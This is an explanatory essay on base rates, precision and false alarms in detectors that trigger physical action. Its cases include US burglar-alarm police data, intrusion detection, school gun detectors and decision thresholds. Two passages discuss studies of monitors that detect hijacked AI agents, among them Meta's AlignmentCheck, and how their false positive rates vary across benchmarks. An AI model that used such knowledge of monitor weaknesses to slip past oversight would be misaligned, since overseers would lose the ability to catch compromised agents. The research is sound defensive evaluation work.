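# Base rates and false alarms when AI classifiers trigger physical action

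## What police records show about burglar alarms

A detector is a device or model that signals when a particular event is happening. Many detectors only inform a person, who decides what to do, but others set off a physical action. Software that recognises guns in camera footage can bring armed police to a school, and a car's emergency system can brake hard for a shape it has classified as a pedestrian. AI lets detectors cover more kinds of events, but many of these are rare. When real events are few and the occasions for error are many, most alarms are false, even if the detector seldom errs on any one occasion.

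Burglar alarms use little or no AI, but they show this problem on a large scale. American cities have sent armed officers to answer them for decades and have kept count of what the officers found.

### From sensor to patrol car

A typical system has contact sensors on the doors and windows, motion detectors indoors, and a control panel with a keypad. If a door opens or something moves while the system is on, and nobody enters the right code, the panel sends a signal to a monitoring company, often in another state. An employee phones the owner. If nobody answers, or the person who answers gives the wrong password, the company calls the police and expects them to send a car. Sampson (2011) describes this process in *False Burglar Alarms*, a police guide funded by the US Justice Department, and notes that very few alarm companies still send their own staff to the property.

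Alarm companies' phone calls to owners stop some false alarms from reaching the police. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Responses to the Problem of False Burglar Alarms*, most jurisdictions require one attempt to reach the owner, and those that also require a call to a second number have seen false calls to police drop by around 25 to 40 percent. In Montgomery County, Maryland, alarm companies cancelled 24 percent of their dispatch requests. Police records therefore reflect the combined effect of sensors and phone calls, and the sensors alone must trip more often than those records suggest. The call is also a weak check, because an owner who answers from another city doesn't know whether someone is in the house.

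### How many alarms are real

*Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response* (Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan, 2020) estimates that 94 to 99 percent of US police responses to alarms are to false alarms. Sampson gives a range of 94 to 98 percent, and higher in some places. The usual national figures are 36 million alarm calls a year, costing $1.8 billion. *Evaluation of alternative policies to combat false emergency calls* (Blackstone, Buck and Hakim, 2005) gives those figures for 2000 and Sampson gives them for 2002, so they probably come from a single estimate and are best treated as approximate.

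The counts from individual cities are firmer. The Salt Lake City Police Department's *Verified Response* reports that 97 of the 10,542 alarms police responded to in 1998 were valid, as were 23 of 8,236 in 1999 and 64 of 9,439 in 2000. The number of valid alarms varied fourfold, but about 99 percent of alarms were false each year. In Dallas, 2.8 percent of some 62,000 alarm calls were valid in 2004. The Associated Press (2014) reported that 28,500 of Austin's 31,760 alarm calls in 2013 were false, or about 90 percent, which is outside the national range.

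Seattle's 911 center received about 13,000 burglary alarm calls from monitoring companies in 2023. According to the Seattle Police Department's *Monitored Alarms*, fewer than 4 percent of those calls were connected to a crime that led to an arrest or a written report.

### What sets them off, and what they cost

Most of Seattle's alarm calls in 2023 came from a homeowner or an employee who tripped a sensor, and many of the others came from old or failing equipment. Sampson's list of user errors includes wrong keypad codes, windows left open when the owner arms the system, roaming pets and helium balloons. Motion detectors installed in the wrong place, storms, faulty lines and mistakes at the monitoring center also cause false alarms. According to the City of Seattle's *Alarm System Monitoring*, power cuts can set off a system with a weak battery. Businesses may have up to three times as many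 false alarms as homes because more people switch the system on and off.

There is little evidence on how much each cause contributes. Sampson cites a British study in which user error accounted for about half of all activations, and Blackstone and colleagues cite another in which insects triggered 30 percent of alarms and pets 10 percent. Neither study provides much evidence about American homes.

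In many of these cases the sensor worked as intended. As the Salt Lake City police point out, a traditional alarm system can detect motion but not criminal intent. An employee who opens the back door at six in the morning and forgets the code produces the same signal as a burglar. A more sensitive or more durable door sensor would not prevent that false alarm. Salt Lake City's police also found that 99 percent of robbery, panic and duress alarms, which are meant to be set off on purpose, were false.

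Each false alarm usually takes two officers about 20 minutes, or 40 officer-minutes. Blackstone and colleagues add about 11 minutes for the dispatcher and estimate that alarms take up 10 to 20 percent of urban patrol time. Salt Lake City's experience suggests that each call takes more officer time. In December 2000 the city began requiring an eyewitness to confirm a burglar alarm before it would send police, a policy called verified response. Responses fell by about 8,500 in the first year, and the police department counted 8,482 officer-hours saved, or about one per avoided response. It valued the saving at $508,920.

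Sampson observes that alarms tend to be in more affluent areas, while burglary concentrates in and around poorer ones, so a department that assigns officers by where its calls come from may move them away from the crime. Police also give alarm calls low priority because most are false. Officers in Salt Lake City took 40 minutes on average to reach an alarm before the change of policy, and police in Southern California took about two and a half hours. Most burglars leave within minutes, and a study of California cities that Blackstone and colleagues cite found 8 arrests in 16,000 alarm responses.

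### Two different rates with one name

The alarm industry argues that the police percentages are misleading because false calls are few relative to the number of systems in use. Margulies (2025), in *SIAC Alert*, a column about the Security Industry Alarm Coalition's work, reports that an average of 87 percent of alarm users in four large US regions had no police dispatch requests in a year.

Both sides calculate correctly, but they divide the same false alarms by different totals, as Seattle's 2023 figures show. If the city had 65,000 alarm customers, an industry figure, and a site-day is one customer's site watched for one day, the year had 65,000 × 365, or about 23.7 million, site-days. These fall into four groups.

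| Seattle, 2023 (site-days) | Crime | No crime |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm call to police | at most 520 | at least 12,480 |
| No alarm call | unknown | about 23.7 million |

Precision is the share of alarms that are true. In Seattle it was at most 520 out of 13,000, or 4 percent. The false share is one minus precision, so it was at least 96 percent. Both calculations use only the top row.

The false positive rate, calculated from the right-hand column, is the share of units without an event that the detector flags anyway. In Seattle, alarms flagged 12,480 of roughly 23.7 million such site-days, about 0.05 percent, or one in 1,900.

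Two more terms depend on the left-hand column. The hit rate is the share of real events that the detector flags, and the base rate is how often the event occurs per unit watched. Alarm records are not enough to calculate either, because a burglar who trips no sensor generates no call. Suppose, for illustration, that Seattle's alarms missed 130 crimes on top of the 520 they detected. The hit rate would be 520 out of 650, or 80 percent, and the base rate 650 crimes in 23.7 million site-days, or one crime per site per century.

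Police and the alarm industry usually call the share of alarms that are false the "false alarm rate". Blackstone and colleagues print a column under that name for Salt Lake City, with 0.99 in nearly every row, and Kitsap County, near Seattle, gives its own "false alarm rate" as 98.8 percent. In statistics the same phrase usually means the false positive rate. In Seattle the false share was at least 96 percent and the false positive rate was 0.05 percent, so anyone who sees the phrase in a contract or sales brochure needs to find out what the false alarms were divided by. Sampson invites a related mistake by treating the 2 to 6 percent of alarms that are valid as a measure of the alarms' reliability. That percentage is the alarms' precision, which doesn't count the days when an alarm correctly does nothing, and those are nearly all the days in a year.

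The 65,000 sites produce at least 12,480 false calls a year, or about 0.19 per site, so an owner can expect about one every five years. Yet at least 24 of every 25 calls the dispatcher receives are false, because site-days without a crime are so common that an error on one in 1,900 of them produces far more false calls than there are crimes to detect. If the alarms had caught all 650 crimes in the illustration, precision would have risen only to about 5 percent. With 520 true calls a year, half of all calls would be true only if each site averaged one false call every 125 years.

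The Seattle Police Department's *2011-2012 Budget Legislation Fiscal Note* reports that false alarms fell from 2,006 a month in 2002 to 892 a month in 2009, but that the "false alarm rate" was still above 97 percent. A rate that high is to be expected. In 2002 the police responded to 24,505 alarms, of which 325 were valid, so 98.7 percent were false. If the number of valid alarms stayed at 325 a year, cutting false alarms by more than half would lower the false share only to about 97 percent. A city that looked only at this percentage would conclude that nothing had improved, although its officers were answering some 13,000 fewer false alarms a year.

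A weakness of the false positive rate is that it depends on the unit used. Bosch (2024), in *Seattle Adopts Verified Alarm Response, Raising Alarm Industry & Public Safety Concerns*, quotes the industry coalition as saying that 85 percent of Seattle's alarm users, about 60,000, have no false alarm in a given year. The other 15 percent have at least one, so the false positive rate is around 15 percent per site per year, compared with 0.05 percent per site per day for the same equipment and calls. The coalition's figures are also hard to reconcile with the industry's claim that a tiny portion of sites causes most false alarms. If about 10,600 users produced Seattle's 12,480 false calls, they averaged little more than one each.

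The customer count is the least certain number in the calculation. FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle Police* gave 65,000 as the number of customers of one company, Washington Alarm, but Margulies gives it as the total for all companies in the city. The coalition's 60,000 users, at 85 percent of the total, imply about 70,000 in all, which fits Margulies better. But in 2009 Seattle collected only about $263,800 in registration fees at $10 per device, which implies about 26,000 devices. Perhaps many alarms went unregistered, or their number has grown greatly since, or the industry's estimates are too high. With 70,000 sites, there would be one false call per site every five or six years, and with 26,000, one every two years. The share of calls that are false would be the same in either case, because it doesn't depend on the customer count.

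### What counts as false

Police decide after the fact whether an alarm was false, based on what they find. Under Seattle's municipal code, an alarm is false if the officer at the scene finds no evidence of a crime or the owner files no police report, unless someone at the premises or watching by video had asked for the police. An alarm is also false if the monitoring company cancels the dispatch, even after officers have arrived. The police department says that an open door or window does not make an alarm valid.

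If a burglar hears the siren and runs off without breaking anything, police record a false alarm, although the owner might reasonably call it a success. This may not be rare, since Blackstone and colleagues cite research attributing 74.3 percent of all incomplete burglaries to the siren. Some of those burglars will have left a damaged lock, but others will have left no trace, and an officer who arrives 40 minutes later has little chance of telling that they were there.

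The official false shares are probably somewhat too high, because some calls counted as false may have been set off by burglars who left no trace, but the error is not large enough to change the general picture. If as many burglars fled without a trace as left one, which is quite possible, Seattle's true precision in 2023 was about 8 percent instead of 4. For it to reach one half, burglars who left no trace would have to account for nearly 6,000 of the 12,480 false calls, or more than 11 for every crime that the police confirmed. That is hard to believe when the department attributes most of the calls to owners and employees.

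Counts of valid alarms also need careful reading. Seattle counted 27 alarm-related arrests in 2012, but that number included domestic violence cases in which someone had pressed a panic button. Those were real emergencies, but they aren't evidence of how well a motion detector finds burglars.

### Whether alarms deter burglary

Precision measures what a dispatch is likely to find, so it leaves out burglaries that never happened because the burglar saw an alarm and went elsewhere. The industry says that preventing those burglaries is the main purpose of alarms. Stan Martin, the coalition's executive director, told the Associated Press that traditional alarms are designed to scare burglars off, not to catch them.

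A fair amount of American evidence suggests that alarms deter burglars. In the studies that Blackstone and colleagues review, homes without an alarm are on average 2.71 times as likely to be burgled as homes with one, and businesses without one are 4.57 times as likely. A study of Newark, New Jersey, found that alarms reduced burglary without pushing it onto nearby houses. In a survey of former burglars, nearly 60 percent said they would consider cameras or other surveillance equipment when choosing a target, and 40 percent said they would pick another target if they found such equipment.

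These results are weaker than they look. People who buy alarms may also buy better locks, so a simple comparison of homes with and without alarms may overstate the alarm's effect. The alarm industry paid for two of the studies that insurers cite, according to the Associated Press. One surveyed burglars in prison, and the other found that alarms protected neighbouring homes. Sampson accepts that alarms are among the more effective deterrents but suggests that an alarm company's window sticker may be enough. Sampson also finds no evidence that the spread of alarms explains the long fall in US burglary, since other crimes fell just as sharply.

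British researchers have questioned whether alarms help at all. They used the Crime Survey for England and Wales, a large household survey that asks burglary victims which security devices they had at the time, to compare homes with and without alarms that had the same locks and lights. In the early and mid-1990s the homes with alarms were generally safer. By 2008 to 2012 most of these comparisons showed no benefit or a higher risk. Rebecca Thompson, one of the researchers, said in Nottingham Trent University's *Research reveals best burglary deterrents, and identifies those most at risk* (2019) that burglar alarms "overall confer no protection". *Mobilising Civil Society Against Residential Burglary* (Sherman, Strang and colleagues, 2017), a review for Denmark, also found no clear evidence that alarms prevent burglary and some evidence that they may increase it. *Domestic burglary drop and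 the security hypothesis* (Tseloni, Farrell and colleagues, 2017) attributes the steep fall in burglary in England and Wales from the mid-1990s chiefly to door locks, window locks and security lighting.

The British comparison is more careful because it holds the other devices constant, but it still cannot show that alarms attract burglars. A household that has been burgled once is more likely to be burgled again and also more likely to buy an alarm, which would make alarms look harmful even if they helped. Alarms may also mark out houses with something worth stealing. Or burglars may have learned that nobody responds to alarms, in which case the many false alarms have weakened the deterrent. The survey cannot separate these explanations, and it does not distinguish a cheap bell from a monitored system. Alarms have probably deterred some burglars in some places, but the size of the effect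 today is unknown.

That uncertainty matters more than precision does to an alarm's value. A siren that drives a burglar away helps the owner even if no patrol car arrives. The police have different costs and benefits to weigh. Seattle's 24,505 responses in 2002 led to 46 arrests, and Blackstone and colleagues put the cost at $31,444 per arrested burglar in their 2005 paper. Whether that is too much depends on how many further burglaries each arrest prevented and what else the officers could have done with the time. The share of alarms that were false, 98.7 percent, doesn't measure either.

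## Predicting how many alarms will be true

Seattle's police know how many of their burglar alarms are false because they have answered thousands of them. A school or transit agency about to buy a detector has no such record, but it can forecast precision from the base rate, the hit rate and the false positive rate. The calculation takes a few minutes, but finding accurate values for the three rates takes much longer, and most wrong forecasts result from errors in those values.

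### From three rates to a precision

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) starts with a medical test that is right 99 percent of the time, both for people who have a disease and for people who don't. One person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 100 are ill, and the test finds 99 of them. The other 999,900 are healthy, and the test wrongly flags 1 percent of them, or 9,999. So 99 of the 10,098 positive results are true, which is just under 1 percent.

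The same steps work for any detector. If b is the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false positive rate, then

precision = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator is the share of all units that contain an event and get flagged. The denominator adds the share that get flagged without containing one. The formula is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given evidence.

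The theorem is easier to use with odds. Before the test, the odds that a person is ill are 1 to 9,999. A positive result multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, h / f, which is how many times more likely a flag is when the event is real than when it isn't. Here it is 0.99 / 0.01, or 99, so the odds become 99 to 9,999, or 1 to 101. A likelihood ratio of 99 is strong evidence, enough to raise an even chance to 99 percent, but it raises a chance of 1 in 10,000 to only about 1 in 100.

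The odds form also shows why the false positive rate matters so much more than the hit rate. The hit rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so raising it from 70 percent to that limit improves the odds by a factor of only 1.43. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth or a thousandth of its value improves the odds tenfold or a thousandfold. For rare events, half of all alarms are true when f is about equal to b × h, which requires a false positive rate roughly as small as the base rate.

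### Axelsson's argument about computer intrusions

Axelsson applied this to software that searches computer logs for signs of intrusion. He imagined a small office network that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. If the software examines records in blocks of ten, it classifies 100,000 blocks a day, two of which contain evidence of an intrusion.

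With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a perfect hit rate gives a precision of about 67 percent, and a hit rate of 70 percent still gives 58 percent. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the software raises about 100 false alarms a day, and precision is about 2 percent even if it misses nothing. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms, more than the ability to recognise intrusions, limits what such a system can do. (His "false alarm rate" is the false positive rate, not the false share.)

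He then compared the requirement with published tests. Several detectors raised false alarms between ten and a thousand times too often. In his scenario, between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would be true. A few detectors came close to the target, including the best system in an evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency, but that evaluation used simulated traffic.

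Axelsson acknowledged that his figure of two intrusions a day was a guess. His view that a lone security officer would stop caring once half the alarms were false was also a guess, based on studies of power stations and factories. His argument still holds under other guesses because the gap between 2 events and 99,998 non-events is so wide. He also expected the problem to grow, since faster computers produce more log data without producing more intruders. A city that adds cameras has the same problem, because it collects more footage without there being more incidents to detect.

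### What the detector watches, and per what

The choice of unit matters as much for cameras as it did for Seattle's burglar alarms. Suppose a vendor says its gun detector is "99 percent accurate" and wrongly flags 1 percent of what it examines. If the 1 percent applies to video frames and the detector examines one frame a second, each camera produces 864 false flags a day. If it applies to camera-days, meaning one camera watched for one day, each camera produces one every 100 days.

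Both units are valid, but they suit different purposes. Engineers test on frames because the model classifies frames. But successive frames look alike, so one umbrella may cause 40 flagged frames and a single alert. The best unit for a forecast is the one for which somebody has to decide whether to act, such as a camera-day for a video system or a person screened at a doorway. The base rate, the hit rate and the false positive rate must all use that unit. Axelsson had the same difficulty and noted that different kinds of intrusion probably need blocks of different lengths.

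Accuracy is also misleading when events are rare. It is the share of all units that the detector classifies correctly, and nearly all units are then non-events. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) points out that a classifier that always predicts the common outcome will have high accuracy.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A transit agency runs gun-detection software on 10,000 cameras. Each camera raises one false flag per 100 days, five visible guns pass the cameras in a year, and the software catches 90 percent of them. In a year the agency gets

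- 10,000 × 365 / 100 = 36,500 false flags, or 100 a day
- 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 true flags

About one flag in 8,100 is true. The odds form gives the same answer. The cameras cover 3.65 million camera-days a year, so the base rate is 1 in 730,000, and the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.01, or 90. The software is 99 percent accurate per camera-day, but a switched-off camera would be 99.9999 percent accurate by the same measure.

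The agency could try to improve either rate.

| False flags per camera | Hit rate 50% | Hit rate 90% | Hit rate 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 100 days | 1 flag in 14,600 true | 1 in 8,100 | 1 in 7,300 |
| One per 10 years | 1 in 400 | 1 in 220 | 1 in 200 |
| One per 1,000 years | 20% true | 31% | 33% |

Raising the hit rate to 100% barely changes the top row. For half the flags to be true, the 10,000 cameras together could raise only 4.5 false flags a year, or about one per camera every 2,200 years. A buyer who asks for "false alerts per camera per year, at sites like ours" will get a number that, unlike "accuracy", can be used directly in this calculation.

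### Estimating a base rate from few events or none

The figure of five guns a year is the least reliable number in the example. If the agency counted them in a single year, the true average could be quite different by chance alone. The standard 95 percent interval for a count of five runs from 1.6 to 11.7, assuming the events are independent. At the low end, one flag in 25,000 would be true, and at the high end, one in 3,500. The base rate is therefore uncertain by a factor of seven, but the decision would be the same at either end of the range. This check is worth doing before spending money on a better estimate.

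Often there are no events to count. Statisticians then use the "rule of three": if nothing happens in n units, the rate is probably below 3 / n, with 95 percent confidence. If ten schools find no gun in five years, they have 50 school-years without an event, so the rate could still be as high as 6 percent a year, or one gun per school every 17 years. The rule works because, at a rate of 3 / n, n units would pass without an event only about one time in twenty.

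A forecaster can estimate the lower end of the range from data on a larger group of schools. Reese (2025), in *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector*, cites the K-12 School Shooting Database, which counted 336 incidents in 2024. The United States has about 130,000 public and private schools, so that is one incident per school in nearly 400 years. But the database counts only incidents in which someone fires a gun, a bullet hits school property or someone brandishes a gun with intent to harm, while a detector at the door is supposed to find every gun that comes in, most of which are never fired.

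Some of those appear in local records. At Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania, which later tested an AI weapon detector, staff or police caught three students exchanging two loaded handguns, according to TribLive's *Hempfield Area schools awaiting funding for weapons detector upgrades*. Assuming, for the arithmetic, that this was the only such case in ten years, the estimate would be one per decade, with an interval from one in 400 years to one every two years. The true rate would be higher if some guns were never found, so a careful forecast for a school might range from one gun in 400 years to one or more a year.

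When events are fairly common, the detector's own flags can be used to estimate the base rate. The share of units it flags should equal b × h + (1 − b) × f, so anyone who knows h and f can solve for b. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) compares more refined methods of this kind and tests whether their intervals contain the true value when the base rate has shifted. Events in the camera example are too rare for these methods. Real guns account for about one flag in 8,100, so an error of a hundredth of a percent in the assumed false positive rate would obscure them.

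The rule of three also applies to false alarms, where it should worry buyers more. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports a test in which one detector raised no false flags on 825 harmless cases. Its false positive rate could still be about 0.4 percent. At that rate, and with the detector's hit rate of 76 percent, about 98 percent of its alarms would be false if the event occurred in one of every 10,000 cases.

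### Why test results don't carry over

Developers usually test a detector on a collection with plenty of real events, because they can't measure the hit rate without them. The precision they get is specific to that collection.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the error in a case where they could check every detection. Their detector scans stock-futures prices for sudden moves to find when US authorities released economic news. They tested it on three sets of candidate dates. Its precision was 100 percent on the Federal Reserve's meeting calendar, where every date had an announcement. It was 91 percent on the first Fridays of each month, 82 percent of which had a jobs report, and 18 percent on a broad range of mid-month business days, only about 10 percent of which had an inflation report. Averaging the first two results would have given a prediction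 of 95.5 percent for the third, while Bayes' theorem gave 17.7 percent.

The Federal Reserve dates included no non-events, so the detector could not raise a false alarm, and its perfect score gives no information about the false positive rate. That rate was very high. By the published counts, the detector accepted 31 percent of the empty Fridays and 35 percent of the empty mid-month days. The theorem worked because these two figures are close. The hit rate was less stable, at 90 percent for the Federal Reserve's announcements and under 70 percent for the others. Huang and colleagues used each set's own hit rate in their predictions, which a buyer would not have known beforehand.

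Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations of software meant to detect when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent, a program that acts through tools such as email and payment services. Attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the test cases, and no evaluation varied the share. They then tested several detectors of their own, one of which had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that it scored a random attacked session higher than a random harmless one 87.9 percent of the time. About 80 percent of its flags would be true on their test set, where half the sessions were attacked. That figure would fall to 7.6 percent if 2 percent of sessions were attacked, and to 0.4 percent if 0.1 percent were.

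The kind of harmless session mattered as much as the number. This detector flagged 12 percent of ordinary harmless sessions but 39 percent of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that resemble attacks. At the same 2 percent attack rate, precision was 11.7 percent if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9 percent if all were hard negatives. AlignmentCheck, a monitor that Meta released, varied even more. Running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 3.8 percent of harmless sessions in one benchmark and 31.3 percent in another. Bayes' theorem can correct for a new base rate, but not for a false positive rate measured on sessions unlike those the classifier will see in use.

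Testing on a realistic mix would avoid the first problem, but the sample has to grow in proportion as events get rarer. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) simulates base rates from one in 100 down to one in a million. At one in a million, a test needs 20 million cases to include 20 real events. Results from fewer events are unreliable. In *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025), some rare findings appeared in as few as 3 to 21 examinations, and sampling noise dominated the estimates. It is easier to measure the hit rate and the false positive rate separately, then combine them with the expected base rate. The hit rate can be measured on a collection of real or staged events, and the false positive rate on a large amount of ordinary material from the place where the detector will run.

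Many detectors also attach a probability to each flag, and that number inherits the base rate of the training data. The correction is again a multiplication of odds:

corrected odds = stated odds × (odds of an event on site / odds of an event in training)

Suppose half the training images contained a gun and the model gives an image a 95 percent chance of containing one, or odds of 19 to 1. If one image in 1,000 on site contains a gun, the corrected odds are 19 × (1/999), or about 1 to 53, and the probability is just under 2 percent. The correction leaves the ranking of images unchanged, so it won't make a poor detector better. It is valid only if the model's probabilities were calibrated on the training mix, meaning that about 95 percent of the images scored at 95 percent contained a gun. Guns and harmless objects must also look the same on site as they did in training, with only their proportions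 different.

### Trials with no action attached

The surest way to learn a detector's false positive rate at a site is to run it there on live data and record its flags without acting on them. Medical researchers call this a silent trial. In *Artificial intelligence in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) regard the lack of local evidence about how AI products perform as a major gap and advocate silent trials as a way to fill it.

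A bad detector reveals itself quickly, but showing that a detector is good takes far longer. The transit agency would see about 100 flags on its first day and could check the footage to find out what had caused them. By the rule of three, supporting the claim that a camera errs only once in 2,200 years requires about 6,700 camera-years without a false flag, which is eight months for all 10,000 cameras. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, and they seldom are. A trial in September would miss any false flags caused by winter coats or the school play.

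Most silent trials include too few real cases to establish the hit rate. Five guns would appear on the agency's cameras in a year, and even if the software caught all five, its true hit rate could be as low as 55 percent. Staged tests, in which staff carry replicas past the cameras outside opening hours, can supply more cases, although people who know they are in a test may hold a gun in more obvious ways. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that a silent trial of a hospital system can expose technical faults and slow responses, but cannot directly show whether the tool saves work or changes anyone's decisions, because nobody sees its output.

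Someone also has to find out which flags were true. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such studies published from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as precision, but far fewer described checking the outputs against the facts on site, and there were no formal guidelines for doing so. In a silent trial of gun detection, a flag that everyone has agreed to ignore may be real. If the system uses cameras, a person can look at each flagged image and call for help if it shows a gun. A device said to find concealed weapons may produce no image, and then the only check is a search.

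### The Wi-Fi detector at Hempfield

Hempfield Area High School tried such a device. Wi-AI, from the Pittsburgh company CurvePoint, measures how people and the things they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals, and its software looks for patterns that it associates with a weapon. The system was installed at five doorways in December 2025 as part of a pilot that CurvePoint expected to cover 15 school districts. Hempfield's agreement set a fee of $60,000 a year. Reese reports that Skip Smith, CurvePoint's chief executive, said the system had identified concealed weapons in lab tests with 95 percent accuracy and a 4 percent false positive rate. Smith admitted that a real school might contain things the system had not learned to handle.

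Those figures were enough to forecast how many alarms would be true. Suppose 1,000 students come in each morning, the 4 percent applies to each student who walks through, and "95 percent accuracy" means a hit rate of 95 percent. (Reese's article doesn't define either figure.) The school would get 40 false flags a morning, or 7,200 in a school year of 180 days. If one student a year brought a gun, which is near the high end of the range above, about one flag in 7,600 would be true. For half the flags to be true, the system could wrongly flag only about one in every 190,000 students who walked through.

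The pilot went worse than the lab tests. In November, TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reported that the software had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The district had hoped for 95 percent accuracy, which could have made Wi-AI the school's main security system, but superintendent Mark Holtzman said, "It's not near 95%." The district decided not to launch the system and will get its money back. Smith described Hempfield as a test site, blamed "environmental challenges" and said that CurvePoint has no date for operational use anywhere.

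Holtzman and Smith gave no count of flags, so the false positive rate in the school is unknown. It was probably well above 4 percent, unless the system was also missing weapons in tests. Binders and bottles are easily mistaken for weapons at a school door, and other products have the same problem. *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026) reports repeated false alarms on spiral notebooks, instrument cases and water bottles in many districts. More training may bring Wi-AI up to its lab results. But 95 percent was the wrong target, because a system that met it and had the lab's 4 percent false positive rate would still have stopped 40 innocent students every morning.

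## Setting the threshold for each action

Whether an alarm deserves a response depends on the forecast precision, the burden of responding to a false alarm, and the benefit of responding to a real one. At Hempfield's doors, 40 false flags a morning would have been intolerable if each had brought armed police, but the school might have put up with them if each had meant a ten-second look inside a bag.

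### Deriving the rule

Let L be the loss from acting on a false alarm and G the gain from acting on a real event, each compared with doing nothing. If an alarm has probability p of being real, acting on it gains p × G on average and loses (1 − p) × L. Acting is worthwhile if the gain is at least as large as the loss, which happens when

p ≥ L / (L + G)

The right-hand side is the threshold for that action. If L and G are equal, the threshold is 50 percent. If G is a hundred times L, it is 1/101, or just under 1 percent, so a detector whose alarms are 98 percent false can still be worth answering. Equivalently, the rule is to act when the odds of a real event are at least L to G. Only the ratio of L to G matters, so nobody has to express either one in dollars.

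The rule applies to each alarm, because average precision can be above the threshold even when most alarms are below it. Suppose G is 100 times L, so the threshold is about 1 percent. Of a system's 1,000 alarms, 100 each have a 30 percent chance of being real, and the other 900 each have a 0.1 percent chance. About 3 percent of all the alarms are real, but the 900 weak alarms include only about one real event. Answering those 900 gains about 90 L and loses about 900 L. The operator should answer the 100 strong alarms and either ignore the rest or find a response to them that loses much less per false alarm.

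### Why a confidence score won't do

Most AI detectors attach a score between 0 and 1 to each flag, and vendors often call it "confidence". The rule can use this score as a probability only if the score is calibrated for the site where the detector runs.

Suppose a school decides to lock down when the chance of a gun is at least 10 percent, which means accepting up to nine false lockdowns for each real gun. Its gun detector scores an image at 95 percent, but because guns are rare at the site, the actual chance that the image shows a gun is just under 2 percent. If the school treats the score as the probability, it will lock down on images like this one and have about 53 false lockdowns for each real gun.

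A software update can also change a model's scores while the threshold stays the same. If the update raises the scores for the same inputs, a threshold of 0.8 lets through flags that it used to stop. An operator who set the threshold by trial and error two versions ago no longer knows what probability it represents.

The remedy is to group past flags by score and count how many in each group were real. These figures are invented.

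| Score | Flags | Real | Share real | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 8,000 | 4 | 0.05% | 0.01% to 0.13% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 1,500 | 6 | 0.4% | 0.15% to 0.9% |
| Above 0.9 | 500 | 15 | 3% | 1.7% to 4.9% |

For an action with a threshold of 1 percent, the operator should act only on scores above 0.9. Someone who treated the scores as probabilities would have acted on all 10,000 flags. The intervals are wide, but none includes 1 percent, so the data are good enough for this decision, though not for an action with a threshold of 3 percent.

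A detector of very rare events may not produce 25 real flags in a decade. Its operator can instead use staged events and ordinary material to estimate a likelihood ratio for each group, then multiply each ratio by the prior odds and convert the result to a probability.

### What a valid alarm had to be worth in Salt Lake City

In 2000, Salt Lake City's police answered 9,439 alarms, and 64 were valid. According to Blackstone and colleagues, the department estimated that each response cost $60, mostly for two officers' time and the use of their car. The year's responses cost about $566,000, or $8,850 for each valid alarm. Counting only police costs, answering every alarm made sense only if responding to a valid one was worth at least that much.

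The cost per valid response varied widely from year to year. At the same $60 per response, it was about $6,500 in 1998 and $21,500 in 1999, when only 23 alarms were valid. Pooling the three years gives $9,200. By 2016, estimates of the cost of a response ranged from $75 to $160.

Responding to a valid alarm is useful only if the officers' arrival changes what happens, such as by catching the burglar, cutting the burglary short or protecting someone inside. Salt Lake City's officers took 40 minutes on average to arrive. Most burglars had gone by then, and officers could often do little more than take a report that the owner could have filed later. In Seattle in 2002, about one valid alarm in seven led to an arrest. At that rate, Salt Lake City's 64 valid alarms would have produced nine arrests, at about $62,500 each. If we assume that a burglary costs its victim $3,000, each arrest would have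 to prevent about 21 further burglaries to justify the expense. Some prolific burglars may commit that many, but the average arrest probably prevents fewer. This calculation leaves out any burglars deterred by knowing that police answer alarms, although a 40-minute response probably doesn't deter many.

The $60 also leaves out several harms, the largest of which may be delay to other calls. After the city stopped answering unverified burglar alarms in December 2000, its average response time for the most urgent calls fell from 12 minutes 4 seconds in 2000 to 5 minutes 32 seconds in 2002. Blackstone and colleagues attribute part of this to the policy and note that the number of patrol officers fell over the same period, which should have slowed responses. The timing fits this explanation less well, because alarm responses dropped by 90 percent in 2001 but urgent calls still took 11 minutes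 12 seconds that year. Blackstone and colleagues suggest that the department needed time to adapt, and mention that the state widened a major highway over the period, which may also have helped. Some of the improvement probably came from the policy, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

Blackstone and colleagues also estimate that the city had 560 fewer burglaries a year than it would have had without the policy, a fall of 26 percent. They compared the city with a weighted mix of other cities that resembled it before the policy, a method called synthetic control. They had alarm data for only ten cities, and they do not claim that the policy caused the fall. Burglaries rose in each of the first two years. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, it still matters, because 56 burglaries a year is nearly as many as the 64 valid alarms police answered in 2000.

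False alarms can also harm the people whom the police wrongly confront. An officer who expects a burglar may meet an employee, a cleaner or the owner's teenage son in the dark. Such encounters rarely end in injury, but even rare injuries can change the result. If one false alarm in 10,000 led to an injury valued at $1 million, that would add $100 to the average cost of a false alarm, more than the cost of the officers' time. A valid response would then have to be worth about $23,500.

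A false alarm can also weaken the response to the next real one, an effect called the cry-wolf effect. In the rule, this lowers G for later alarms. If police answer slowly because most alarms are false, they accomplish less when an alarm is real, so an alarm must be more likely to be real to justify answering it.

### Different actions, different thresholds

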